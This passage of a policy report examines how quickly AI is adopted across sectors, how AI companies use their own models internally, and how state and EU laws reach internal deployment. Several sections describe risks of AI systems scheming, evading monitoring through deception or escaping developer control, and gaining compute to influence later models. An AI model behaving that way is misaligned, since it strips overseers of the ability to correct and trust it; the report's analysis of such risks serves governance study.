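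This argument works better against limits on developing AI than against limits on particular uses. A manufacturer could hide a smuggled spinning machine, but a hospital can't bill an insurer for an unauthorised diagnostic system it uses in secret. Regulation would also have to hold growth down for several decades to defeat Erdil and Besiroglu's forecast, and they accept that it may delay AI's economic impact. A five-year delay in medicine would fit their view but still be well over the two-year threshold.

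### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. In the two weeks to 1 November 2026, 25.0% of businesses with employees said they had. The share was 17.3% in mid-November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tabulation by a health-care consultant.

Comparisons with earlier years are misleading because the survey question has changed. Until November 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services". It now asks about use in any business function, so a bakery that uses a chatbot only for its accounts counts as a user. Under the old wording, 3.8% of all firms and 13.8% of firms in the information sector used AI, according to the Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023). At the start of 2025, around 9% of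 firms planned to use AI within six months, and about that share were using it by the end of June, according to a Federal Reserve note (2026). Much of the increase to 17% in November probably came from the broader wording.

A second change followed in October 2026, when an executive order led the Census Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question and add a note giving the old name (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). In the first survey with the new wording, the share of firms that answered "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, while the share that answered "yes" fell from 24.6% to 24.2%. Nobody has established whether the new name caused this, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*.

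AI use varies widely by industry. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts it at 39.7% in the information sector in early May 2026, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and around 14% in retail. Poets&Quants for Undergrads, a news site about business education, reports higher figures from another round of the survey: 43.7% for information, 37.6% for professional and technical services, and 36.0% for finance. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* shows that agriculture, transportation and construction, which involve more physical work, lag well behind office-based industries nationally.

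Health care is slow to adopt AI for some uses but not for others. In the survey for the two weeks to 4 October 2026, the last before the change of name, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, compared with 24.6% of all businesses. The sector still trails information and finance, as it did on the old question in research that TechTarget's *Healthcare AI adoption lags behind other sectors* describes. But a clinic that uses AI only to draft letters counts as a user. The long lag in medicine applies mainly to uses that need authorisation, which a figure for the whole sector doesn't show separately.

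Smaller firms also use AI less than large ones. Willison calculates that 40.7% of US firms with at least 250 employees used AI in the surveys up to early October 2026, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four. IT-Online reports that across the OECD, 52% of large enterprises used AI in 2025, but only 20% of all enterprises with ten or more employees did. The OECD expects this gap to last until at least 2030 without targeted support, because smaller firms often lack money, skills and digital infrastructure.

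These percentages don't measure how much work AI does. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. That share is much higher than in the Census data, so the result depends heavily on whom researchers ask and how. Yet the executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years.

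### Lags by sector

The lags below have different starting points, so they can't be ranked precisely. Where nobody has put dates on a lag, the table gives the state of adoption instead.

| Sector or use | Main friction | Observed lag or state of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Coding assistants in ordinary software work | Distrust of the output | Widespread one to four years after release (Bengio and colleagues) |
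| Agents in safety-regulated software work | Lack of proof that the output is safe | Experimental agents remain outside regular use (Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues) |
| AI diagnosis | Authorisation, payment rules and clinical integration | Often three to five years after human-level accuracy in research; for IDx-DR, nearly four years from authorisation to a national Medicare price |
| Driverless taxis | Building and running the cars; permits | Five years from the first ride alone on public roads to a public driverless service in one area |
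| US East and Gulf coast ports | Union opposition | Contracts bar full automation from 2018 to 2030; Rotterdam has had an automated terminal since 1993 |
| Australian energy, water and communications | Security regulation | Cautious official adoption, but unapproved use at 26 of 27 organisations (Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues) |
| Smaller firms in OECD countries | Money, skills and digital infrastructure | 20% of all firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, against 52% of large ones (IT-Online) |

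## How quickly AI companies have taken up their own tools

AI companies leave few records comparable to the approval dates, insurance claims and union contracts that show when delays occurred in hospitals and ports. Most of what outsiders know about the companies' internal use of AI comes from figures they choose to publish, most commonly the share of their code that AI writes.

### Code at Google and Anthropic

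Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. By autumn 2025 the share was 50%, a figure that *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) also uses. In April 2026 Google put the share at 75%.

According to Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, its Claude models accounted for a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into the company's shared codebase before February 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code, as a research preview in February 2025.

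Anthropic calculates the share by counting the lines of code merged into production and identifying which came from Claude. It considers the result conservative because the method misses some of Claude's lines and because the lines not attributed to Claude include code that other software generated automatically. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code.

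The difference between these measures caused a dispute in 2025. In March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later he said this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it applied to many teams but not uniformly. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that Claude was then writing 90% of merged code on only a minority of teams, and about 50% across the company. Outsiders can't check the estimate because it rests partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, but it adds a midpoint to the rise, for which Anthropic's essay gives only the start and end figures.

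A newer figure comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus it filed on 26 October for its stock-market listing. According to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), Anthropic reported there that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September. Anthropic also acknowledged that no third party had verified several of its operating metrics. Companies can be liable to investors for false statements in a prospectus, which is a reason to trust the figure more than a remark in an interview. But it is less informative than the May figure because Anthropic did not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a batch of edits.

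### What a share of code leaves out

Writing code is only part of AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) roughly divides the work between research engineers and research scientists. The engineers write and fix code, build datasets and keep experiments running. The scientists think of hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas get computing power. A company could have AI write all of its code and still leave most of the scientists' work to people.

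The share of code written by AI also doesn't show how much direction a person gave. A line counts the same whether an engineer specified the design in detail or typed a one-sentence request. A line in a throwaway display of test results also counts as much as a line in a change that makes training cheaper. Redwood Research argues that AI makes low-value code so easy to produce that AI's share of code can rise steeply while useful output rises only a little.

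Anthropic's figures suggest that much of Claude's code came on top of what engineers were already producing. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the other 20% was about 1.6 times the full daily amount in 2024. The calculation is rough, since it combines a figure for the typical engineer with a share for the whole company, and some of the other 20% was machine-generated. But it shows that AI can write 80% of a company's code without having taken over 80% of the work people used to do.

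Extra code can be useful. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, so without AI it probably wouldn't have been done.

Once the share of code is close to 100%, it also can't show further increases in use. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* describes another measure, taken from Anthropic's amended prospectus, which values the company's internal use of Claude at customer prices. By that measure, use grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, doubling about once a month. In April, its monthly value passed the company's monthly spending on staff, excluding pay in shares. Some of the growth may reflect a shift to more expensive models, and Anthropic doesn't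 pay customer prices for its own use. Still, the measure shows a surge in use during months when the share of code could rise only a few percentage points.

### From code to research

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index meant to cover all of its AI research and development. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains the two levels that matter most at present. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of the work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

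Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. In roughly two thirds of the August work, Claude did large parts under a person's close direction (AL3). More than 90% of the work that month was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate work done by AI. If Claude overrates its contribution by a constant amount, the measured level is too high but the increase is roughly right. If newer models rate more generously than older ones, the increase is overstated too. Ghaffary,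 in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can speed up the development of future models. However, the index measures the share of work done by Claude, and a company can hand over a quarter of its work to AI without finishing any sooner.

METR provides a partial outside check. Between August and October 2026, it examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff, and found that the company's researchers used the models mainly as assistants and not as replacements, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. This fits an index in which "collaborates" is still much more common than "leads". METR also estimated, with wide uncertainty, that Anthropic's AI was improving almost twice as fast as before. Anthropic removed from the public version of METR's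 findings most of the evidence that METR considered strongest. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details would help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

In a September 2026 post called *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. The announcement is mostly about capability, because it doesn't include a figure for how much of OpenAI's research passes through the system. OpenAI's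 next goal is a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

### Why the companies' figures can't be compared

| Company and date | Figure | What it counts | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, October 2024 to April 2026 | 25%, then 50%, then 75% | New code that AI generated | Google |
| Anthropic, before February 2025 to May 2026 | Low single digits, then over 80% | Lines merged into production and attributed to Claude | Anthropic |
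| Anthropic, autumn 2025 | About 50% | Merged lines | Redwood Research, from public statements and private conversations |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Over 90% | Contributions to the codebase, undefined | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, February to August 2026 | Under 1%, then 26% | AI research and development work that Claude leads | Anthropic, with its own models as raters |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Milestone reached | Ability to do research tasks of a few days under direction | OpenAI |

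Google's 75% in April and Anthropic's 80% in May are not directly comparable, because Google counts new code and Anthropic counts merged lines. Even one company can report very different shares depending on what it counts. In June 2024 Google's researchers wrote that AI-based completion accounted for half of the characters in its engineers' code, excluding pasted text. Four months later Pichai put AI's share of new code at a quarter. The lower figure does not mean that Google's engineers had halved their use of AI.

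Anthropic's figures for code volume have a similar problem. The company's essay gives an eightfold increase per engineer for the second quarter of 2026, and its prospectus gives an increase of more than 45-fold for the third. The first figure is for merged code from a typical engineer, while the second is an average for "contributed" code. Use may have jumped that much, but a few people running very large numbers of agents could also raise the average without changing what the typical engineer does.

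Companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so a high figure for its own engineers serves as advertising, according to Infobae, citing the trade publication AI News Today. A company whose engineers disliked its tools would have no reason to announce it, so the published figures probably come from the companies and teams where adoption went best.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures that would give a fuller picture. Five come from experiments, and these include tests of AI on research tasks, comparisons between people working with and without AI, and yearly reductions in the computing power needed for a given result. The other nine come from surveys or company records. Several of these would help to date adoption:

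- how researchers divide their time between activities, recorded automatically
- how far AI takes part in major decisions, such as which research to pursue or when to start a large training run
- how much computing power goes to each kind of research activity
- computing costs as a share of all spending on AI research
- which actions AI may take without a person's approval

Other measures assess how well people oversee the work, such as how many defects in AI-written code escape review. Chan and colleagues want companies to track the measures together, because each has weaknesses that others can offset.

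A falling number of researchers would be one sign of automation, but a company's total headcount can rise while it automates. According to its recent disclosures, Anthropic grew from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, and Claude took over most of the coding in the same period. Those totals include sales and other staff, so they aren't a count of researchers. Anthropic also compared the value of its internal Claude use with its staff costs. This resembles the proposed measure of computing as a share of research spending, except that Anthropic used customer prices and included use outside research.

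Hours of work are also hard to interpret. Anthropic said that in March 2026 its agents worked more hours than its people for the first time. But according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. If the count of agent hours includes this waiting, it greatly exaggerates how much work they do.

Staff surveys are cheap and cover tasks that code counts miss, but their results can be unreliable. METR (2026) reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions weren't detailed enough, and METR objected to how Anthropic had framed them. METR's earlier research also found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

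Some of the more useful measures would reveal commercial secrets, so Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report them confidentially to governments, which could publish industry-wide totals. Outside researchers could estimate staff numbers and the use of computing power from public sources.

### Use before public release

The report by Toner and colleagues comes from a closed workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held in July 2025. Participants came from frontier AI companies, government, universities and civil society. They disagreed widely about how far AI could automate its own development, but the report treats it as settled that leading companies use their best models to build better ones, and that their researchers often start using a new model before the public can. With each new generation of models, researchers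 hand over tasks that previously needed a person.

Much of the evidence is anecdotal. One successful researcher said that on well-chosen tasks AI did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a frontier company had used internal tools to generate about a thousand environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself. Toner and colleagues add that private conversations confirmed that use was widespread and "not merely marketing hype". Some of those people worked for the companies concerned, but they spoke in a closed meeting, where they had less reason to promote a product.

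AI researchers know both the models and the work they want done. Toner and colleagues point out that this knowledge also affects the models, because teams tend to develop and test them in ways that suit AI research.

Anthropic's data on the success of coding sessions supports the finding about early use, because it has two entries for the model Mythos Preview, one of them marked "internal access". Toner and colleagues warn that outsiders depend on patchy, voluntary disclosures for nearly all such information, and that the first transparency laws for frontier AI don't focus on it. Outsiders therefore don't know how long internal users usually have a model before the public does.

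### Turning the figures into lags

Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code took about 15 months to rise from almost nothing to over 80%. The lag between Claude becoming able to do the work and Anthropic using it for that work was probably shorter, because Claude improved throughout. In its essay, Anthropic estimates that the length of task AI models can complete has been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, the agents of May 2026 could handle tasks about 13 times as long as those of February 2025. The later agents probably wrote a good deal of code that the earlier ones could not have written well enough to use.

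The speed at which Claude's share of Anthropic's code rose limits how long the lag between ability and use could have been, but it doesn't show that there was any lag. The lag would be longest if Claude Code could already write 80% of the code on the day of its release. In that case, the lag to half use was about eight months, if Redwood Research's estimate for October 2025 is right, and the lag to 80% was 15 months. It is more realistic to suppose that Claude became able to write half the code only in June 2025, which shortens the lag to half use to four months. The 15-month rise would also fit with no lag at all, if engineers put every improvement to work on the day it arrived.

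The longest possible lags depend on the date from which they are measured. Anthropic's staff probably had Claude Code before the public did. If they had it six months earlier, those lags become 14 and 21 months, still under two years.

Google's lag can only be calculated from October 2024, when AI already wrote a quarter of its code. AI's share reached half about a year later and 75% after 18 months. Those periods would be the lag if the tools of October 2024 could already have written three quarters of the code, but they were much weaker than the ones Google had in 2026, so the true lag was probably much shorter. How long Google took to reach the first quarter is unclear.

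The timing of Anthropic's increases also suggests that the limit was mostly what the AI could do. Code merged per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code rather than only suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. If habits or management had been the main obstacle, the increases would more likely have come well after the models improved. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic releases models so often that any increase will closely follow a release.

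Comparing the index with Anthropic's data on coding sessions gives an estimate of how long the company took to let Claude lead research. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up from 26% in November 2025, when it failed too often to be ready to lead such work. If it became ready between those months, Anthropic took between three and nine months to let it lead a quarter of the company's research and development. This range is approximate because Claude judged whether the sessions succeeded, employees chose which tasks to give it, and open-ended coding isn't the same as research.

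These figures suggest that the leading model developers start using a new coding capability regularly within a few months, and usually use it for half of the work it suits in less than a year. Davidson's expectation that use within AI research would follow capability "fairly closely" has held up well for coding, but less clearly for the rest of research, where the record covers only a few months at one company. Adoption was still slower than Amodei forecast. He predicted 90% within six months, but Claude's share of merged code passed 80% only by the fourteenth month after his prediction.

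AI companies may have used their own tools for some tasks before it was worthwhile. Redwood Research mentions that employees may use AI as much as possible to learn how to get the most from it and to test their own product. An ordinary company would wait until the tool saved money. Adopting early is an advantage for AI companies, but heavy use at Anthropic in the first months doesn't prove that Claude was already profitable for those tasks.

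### Smaller firms, chip designers and data-centre operators

There is little evidence of how quickly AI companies other than the largest model developers have adopted AI. Amodei said in 2025 that AI also wrote 90% of the code at some companies Anthropic works with, but he didn't name them or give figures for each. Smaller AI developers do much the same digital work and can buy many of the same tools, so they probably lag only a little, although those that depend on another company's model have to wait for its public release.

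Toner and colleagues include the design and manufacture of better chips in their definition of AI research and development, but their examples of current use come from companies that build models. Google reports that it has used a system called AlphaChip since 2020 to lay out parts of its own AI chips. AlphaChip does one narrow task, so its use doesn't show how fast chip designers adopt general coding agents. A design error that survives until manufacture costs far more than a software fault that an engineer can fix the same day, so chip designers have good reason to check more and adopt AI tools more slowly.

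Google's use of AI to cool its data centres is one example with known dates. In 2016 a system from DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, recommended cooling settings, and human operators decided whether to apply them. By August 2018 a later version controlled the cooling directly under the operators' supervision. The change took about two years at a company that employed both the system's developers and the data centres' operators. Some of that time went into improving the system and adding safeguards, so the delay in adoption was shorter than two years.

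## What the law requires of AI used inside AI companies

AI companies could adopt their own coding tools within months partly because they did not need anyone's permission. They still don't as of December 2026. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws that affect how developers use their models internally, but none requires a regulator to approve a model before the company's own staff can use it. The laws require plans, risk assessments and reports, and Illinois will add yearly audits in 2028.

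### Three state laws

*California SB 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a company that keeps a model to itself does not have to publish the transparency report required on deployment.

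Other duties do apply to internal use. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. For example, the model might help someone make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. In the framework, the developer must explain how it reviews its safeguards before using a model "extensively internally", and how it deals with the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. The office keeps these summaries confidential.

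The company does not have to wait for a reply. Any delay comes mainly from promises in its own framework. If it commits to a six-week safety test before extensive internal use, SB 53 requires it to run the test, and most staff get each new model six weeks later than they otherwise would. These delays don't accumulate, because each model waits only for its own test. A company that finds the test too slow can rewrite the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

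The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes nearly the same duties. Under the act, a large developer also may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, and operating a model would naturally include internal use. But the statement contains only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. Since it does not list models, a registered company can train a new one and start using it without filing again. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The first registration may take a company's lawyers a few weeks.

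New York is also hiring people to read what the companies send. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes a new office within the Department of Financial Services and a research centre at Binghamton University that will help review the companies' frameworks. The centre has $55 million in donations and capital. A company that wants to report on internal use less often than every three months needs the office's agreement, whereas in California it only has to give notice.

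In July 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Registration starts in January 2027, and a year later developers must begin publishing a framework and hiring an auditor. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer and must be able to see unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. An auditor can embarrass a company that broke its own rules, but cannot stop it from using a model and might not report until months after the use.

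All three laws require developers to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. This could easily happen during internal use. The laws require the company only to report the incident, not to stop using the model, though it might well do so.

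The fines are small relative to revenue. New York and Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for a company that barely meets the $500 million revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6% of a year's revenue. A developer that expects months of faster research from a new model would lose more by holding it back than by paying the fine, although it might still worry about its reputation.

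Another California bill, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let private bodies approved by the state certify AI models. A certificate would have given the developer some protection in lawsuits. Because certification was voluntary, the developer could still have used an uncertified model internally.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. How far they apply to a model that never leaves the company is open to interpretation. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service in the EU for its "own use". It exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper (2026) argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that this exemption should not cover a model that speeds up commercial AI development.

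The rules for general-purpose models apply when a developer places a model on the market. According to an explanatory passage in the Act, this includes building the model into a system that the developer puts into service. An internal agent needs tools and access to the company's computers, so Kwon and Casper think most models in regular internal use would count as placed on the market.

The Act's Code of Practice sets out how developers can comply. For the most capable models, it requires signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to produce a detailed report on each model placed on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for purely internal models, regulators would mostly see only a high-level description of the company's safety procedures. But if building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, as they argued earlier,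 the detailed report would seem to be due as well.

Even on the stricter reading, the developer carries out the assessment itself and does not have to wait for a licence. Article 93 of the Act allows the European Commission to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which is a stronger power than any in the three state laws. But this power is aimed at models on the market, and an American company could keep an internal model out of its European offices.

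The delays in the last column of this table are estimates based on what each law requires, because the laws are too new for anyone to have measured the actual delays.

| Law | Duties that reach internal use | In force | Approval needed first? | Likely delay to internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, risk summaries, incident reports | January 2026 | No | Under three months per model, mostly for the company's own tests |
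| New York RAISE Act | The same, plus registration | January 2027 | No, but the company must register | The same, plus a few weeks for the first registration |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same, plus yearly audits | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | No, but the company must register | The same; audits add work but no waiting period |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Risk assessment throughout a model's life, if the Act covers the model | August 2025 | No | Under three months per model; longer only if the Commission intervenes |

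### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper identify three reasons why internal systems may escape the oversight that legislators intended. The first is unclear scope, since neither California nor New York defines "extensive" internal use. It could depend on how many employees use a model, how long they have used it, or how much the company relies on the results. Until a court or regulator decides, the company can judge for itself whether its use is extensive.

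The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to give the government their code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) on request. It would also forbid developers who don't comply from deploying their models. But the bill defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not stop a company from using its model internally.

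The second gap is that the rules are written for a product with distinct versions. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then spends February training it daily on the company's own code and connecting it to new tools. By March the model may be able to do much more, but if the company regards each change as minor, it doesn't have to disclose them before its next quarterly summary. The EU's Code of Practice suits this problem better because it ties reassessment to changes in what a model can do, but the developer still judges whether a change is big enough to require reassessment.

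The third gap is in what officials know about internal models. Customers complain about a released model, researchers test it and journalists write about it, but none of this happens with an internal model. Officials who want to inspect one must first know that it exists, and they usually depend on the company to tell them. New York's register will identify the developers but not their internal models, and the quarterly summaries don't include the underlying test results.

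Illinois passed its law after Kwon and Casper wrote their paper, and the law partly closes this third gap. Auditors will see material that the public can't, and employees who report serious dangers or violations are protected. However, the auditor mainly checks whether the company followed the law and its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass every year.

These gaps worry people who want more oversight, but they also make a long regulatory delay less likely. A company that is unsure whether a rule covers its new research agent can usually decide for itself and continue using it. The rules may even encourage internal use, because if releasing a model brings more paperwork and public scrutiny, a developer has a reason to keep its best model internal for longer.

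Kwon and Casper discuss several remedies without endorsing any of them. Duties could begin when a company relies on a system for important work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or removes its usual safeguards. A simpler trigger would be the total computing power used to run the system, which is easier to verify but a poor guide to danger. Regulators could also inspect continuous logs, or block a company's public releases until it shows that its internal use complies. Most of these remedies would add work but not a long delay. Blocking releases could reduce the company's income, but the company could keep using its models internally in the meantime.

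### The case for governing internal use

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, argued for such rules before any of the three states had acted. Its report *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that the most advanced systems exist first inside the companies that develop them. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a company gains a great deal by automating their work. The leading company can use its lead to get further ahead, and may sell less of its best AI to keep competitors from benefiting. Some systems might then never be used outside the company.

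Stix and colleagues focus on two dangers. The first is that a company might unknowingly assign its research to an AI system that is scheming, or secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Such a system could use its research role to gain access to more computers and influence later models. The second is that rapid internal progress, unnoticed by outsiders, could give a company enough power to undermine democratic institutions.

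They point out that regulation of other dangerous industries starts before a product reaches the market. Rules on biological agents, toxins and new chemicals restrict who may handle these substances in a laboratory and what precautions those people must take. The comparison supports controls on access more than it supports long delays, since a laboratory with the right permits can work with a dangerous organism every day.

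Stix and colleagues also reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts and found that most could be read as using "deploy" to cover more than public release. The state legislatures later ruled out that reading by defining "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, then wrote separate duties for internal use.

The report's recommendations are addressed to companies. Before using a highly advanced system internally, a company would test it for scheming and put safeguards in place. It would limit access to staff who need the system, and set up one body to decide on internal deployment and another to monitor it. It would also share its test results with selected officials and prepare emergency plans with the government. Two months of testing would delay adoption by two months. The delay could be much longer if a system failed and nobody knew how to fix it, but then the company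 would arguably not yet have a system it could safely use.

### Washington since September

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to press reports. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it is a self-imposed commitment, like the pauses companies have adopted, rather than regulation.

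The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection and competition law, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, one of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. An investigation does not stop anyone from using a model, but a resulting order could. In 2021 the commission required the photo-app company Everalbum to delete facial-recognition models it had developed using customers' photos. A similar order against a frontier developer could end the company's internal use of a model, though a dispute about one company's conduct would be unlikely to affect the whole industry.

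Further federal law has become more likely, though its content is unclear. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (27 November 2026) reports that large new majorities in Congress, which it attributes partly to public concern about AI, promise legislation. The Trump administration has strongly opposed state laws on AI developers, as Levi and colleagues note, so a federal law might replace the state rules with weaker ones. Meanwhile, New York's attorney general set up a unit on 17 November to enforce the state's own law and has encouraged employees of AI companies to report wrongdoing.

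### Rules that could cause a delay of more than two years

The closest proposal from inside the industry to a licence before internal use comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency laws are no longer enough, and that governments should regulate frontier models somewhat as they regulate aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block deployment of a model that failed.

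Amodei writes of blocking a model's "release" and "deployment". If Congress defined deployment as the states do, his proposal would not cover internal use. If the definition included internal use, the delay would depend on how the licence worked. A regulator with a 90-day deadline would delay each model by about three months. Approval could take much longer, as it does for drugs. Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European system. A licence for AI could take more than two years if the regulator had no deadline, or if it required proof that a model was not scheming and nobody knew how to prove that.

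The main objection is that regulators often know too little to make good decisions about a new technology. Amodei accepts that this is a general danger, and that officials could use the power to favour or punish particular companies, but he thinks AI's risks are now clear enough to justify limited powers. None of the laws in force requires such a licence.

**Limits on computing power.** In 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation that expects superhuman AI to be catastrophic, proposed an international cap on the computing power used to train a model. Such a cap would delay new capabilities, but a company could still adopt the models it already had. To delay adoption directly, a government would have to limit the computing power that developers use to run agents or experiments.

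The main objection to a fixed limit on computing power, raised by Erdil and Besiroglu, is that better algorithms weaken it. At the rates they cite, developers could after two years get the same result with between a sixth and a third of the computing power. The state laws use the threshold of 10^26 operations only to determine which developers have to comply, not to limit how much computing power they may use. Restrictions on building data centres could have a similar effect to a cap, but they usually have other purposes.

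**Mandatory human control of research.** *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, proposed prohibiting AIs from improving AIs. A milder law could let AI help with research but require people to choose the experiments and approve the results. Such a law would have no waiting period, but it could hold back the most advanced uses for as long as it stayed in force.

The effect of a law restricting AI's work inside AI companies would depend heavily on its wording. Judging by Anthropic's index for August 2026, a ban on fully autonomous research would have stopped no work at the company, while a rule that people must closely direct every task would have affected the quarter of the work that Claude led. By 2028, even a ban on fully autonomous research might prevent a lot of profitable work.

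Enforcement is the main difficulty. If the law required a person to approve each experiment, a company could ask one employee to approve hundreds a day, and an inspector would struggle to tell this from real supervision. Existing state laws require companies to manage the risk that a model evades oversight, but they don't reserve any part of research for people.

**An international agreement.** Under the institute's proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that enforces the cap. This addresses the objection that a country restricting its own developers only helps its rivals. An agreement that both governments could verify might last for decades and could include any of the other three rules.

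It would also be the hardest to achieve. Each government would need to be confident that the other was not running a secret project, and internal research is harder to observe than a public release. In September 2026 the US government announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for discussing incidents. Such talks could lead to limits, but the announcement did not impose any.

All four rules could therefore pass the two-year test, but they would first have to become law. Amodei points out that Congress can take several years to act, and in that time the companies would grow more dependent on their own tools. A strict rule that took effect in 2029 would force them to give up systems that already did much of their research. It would probably face more opposition than it would have in 2024, unless a serious accident had changed people's minds.

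### Could clear rules speed adoption?

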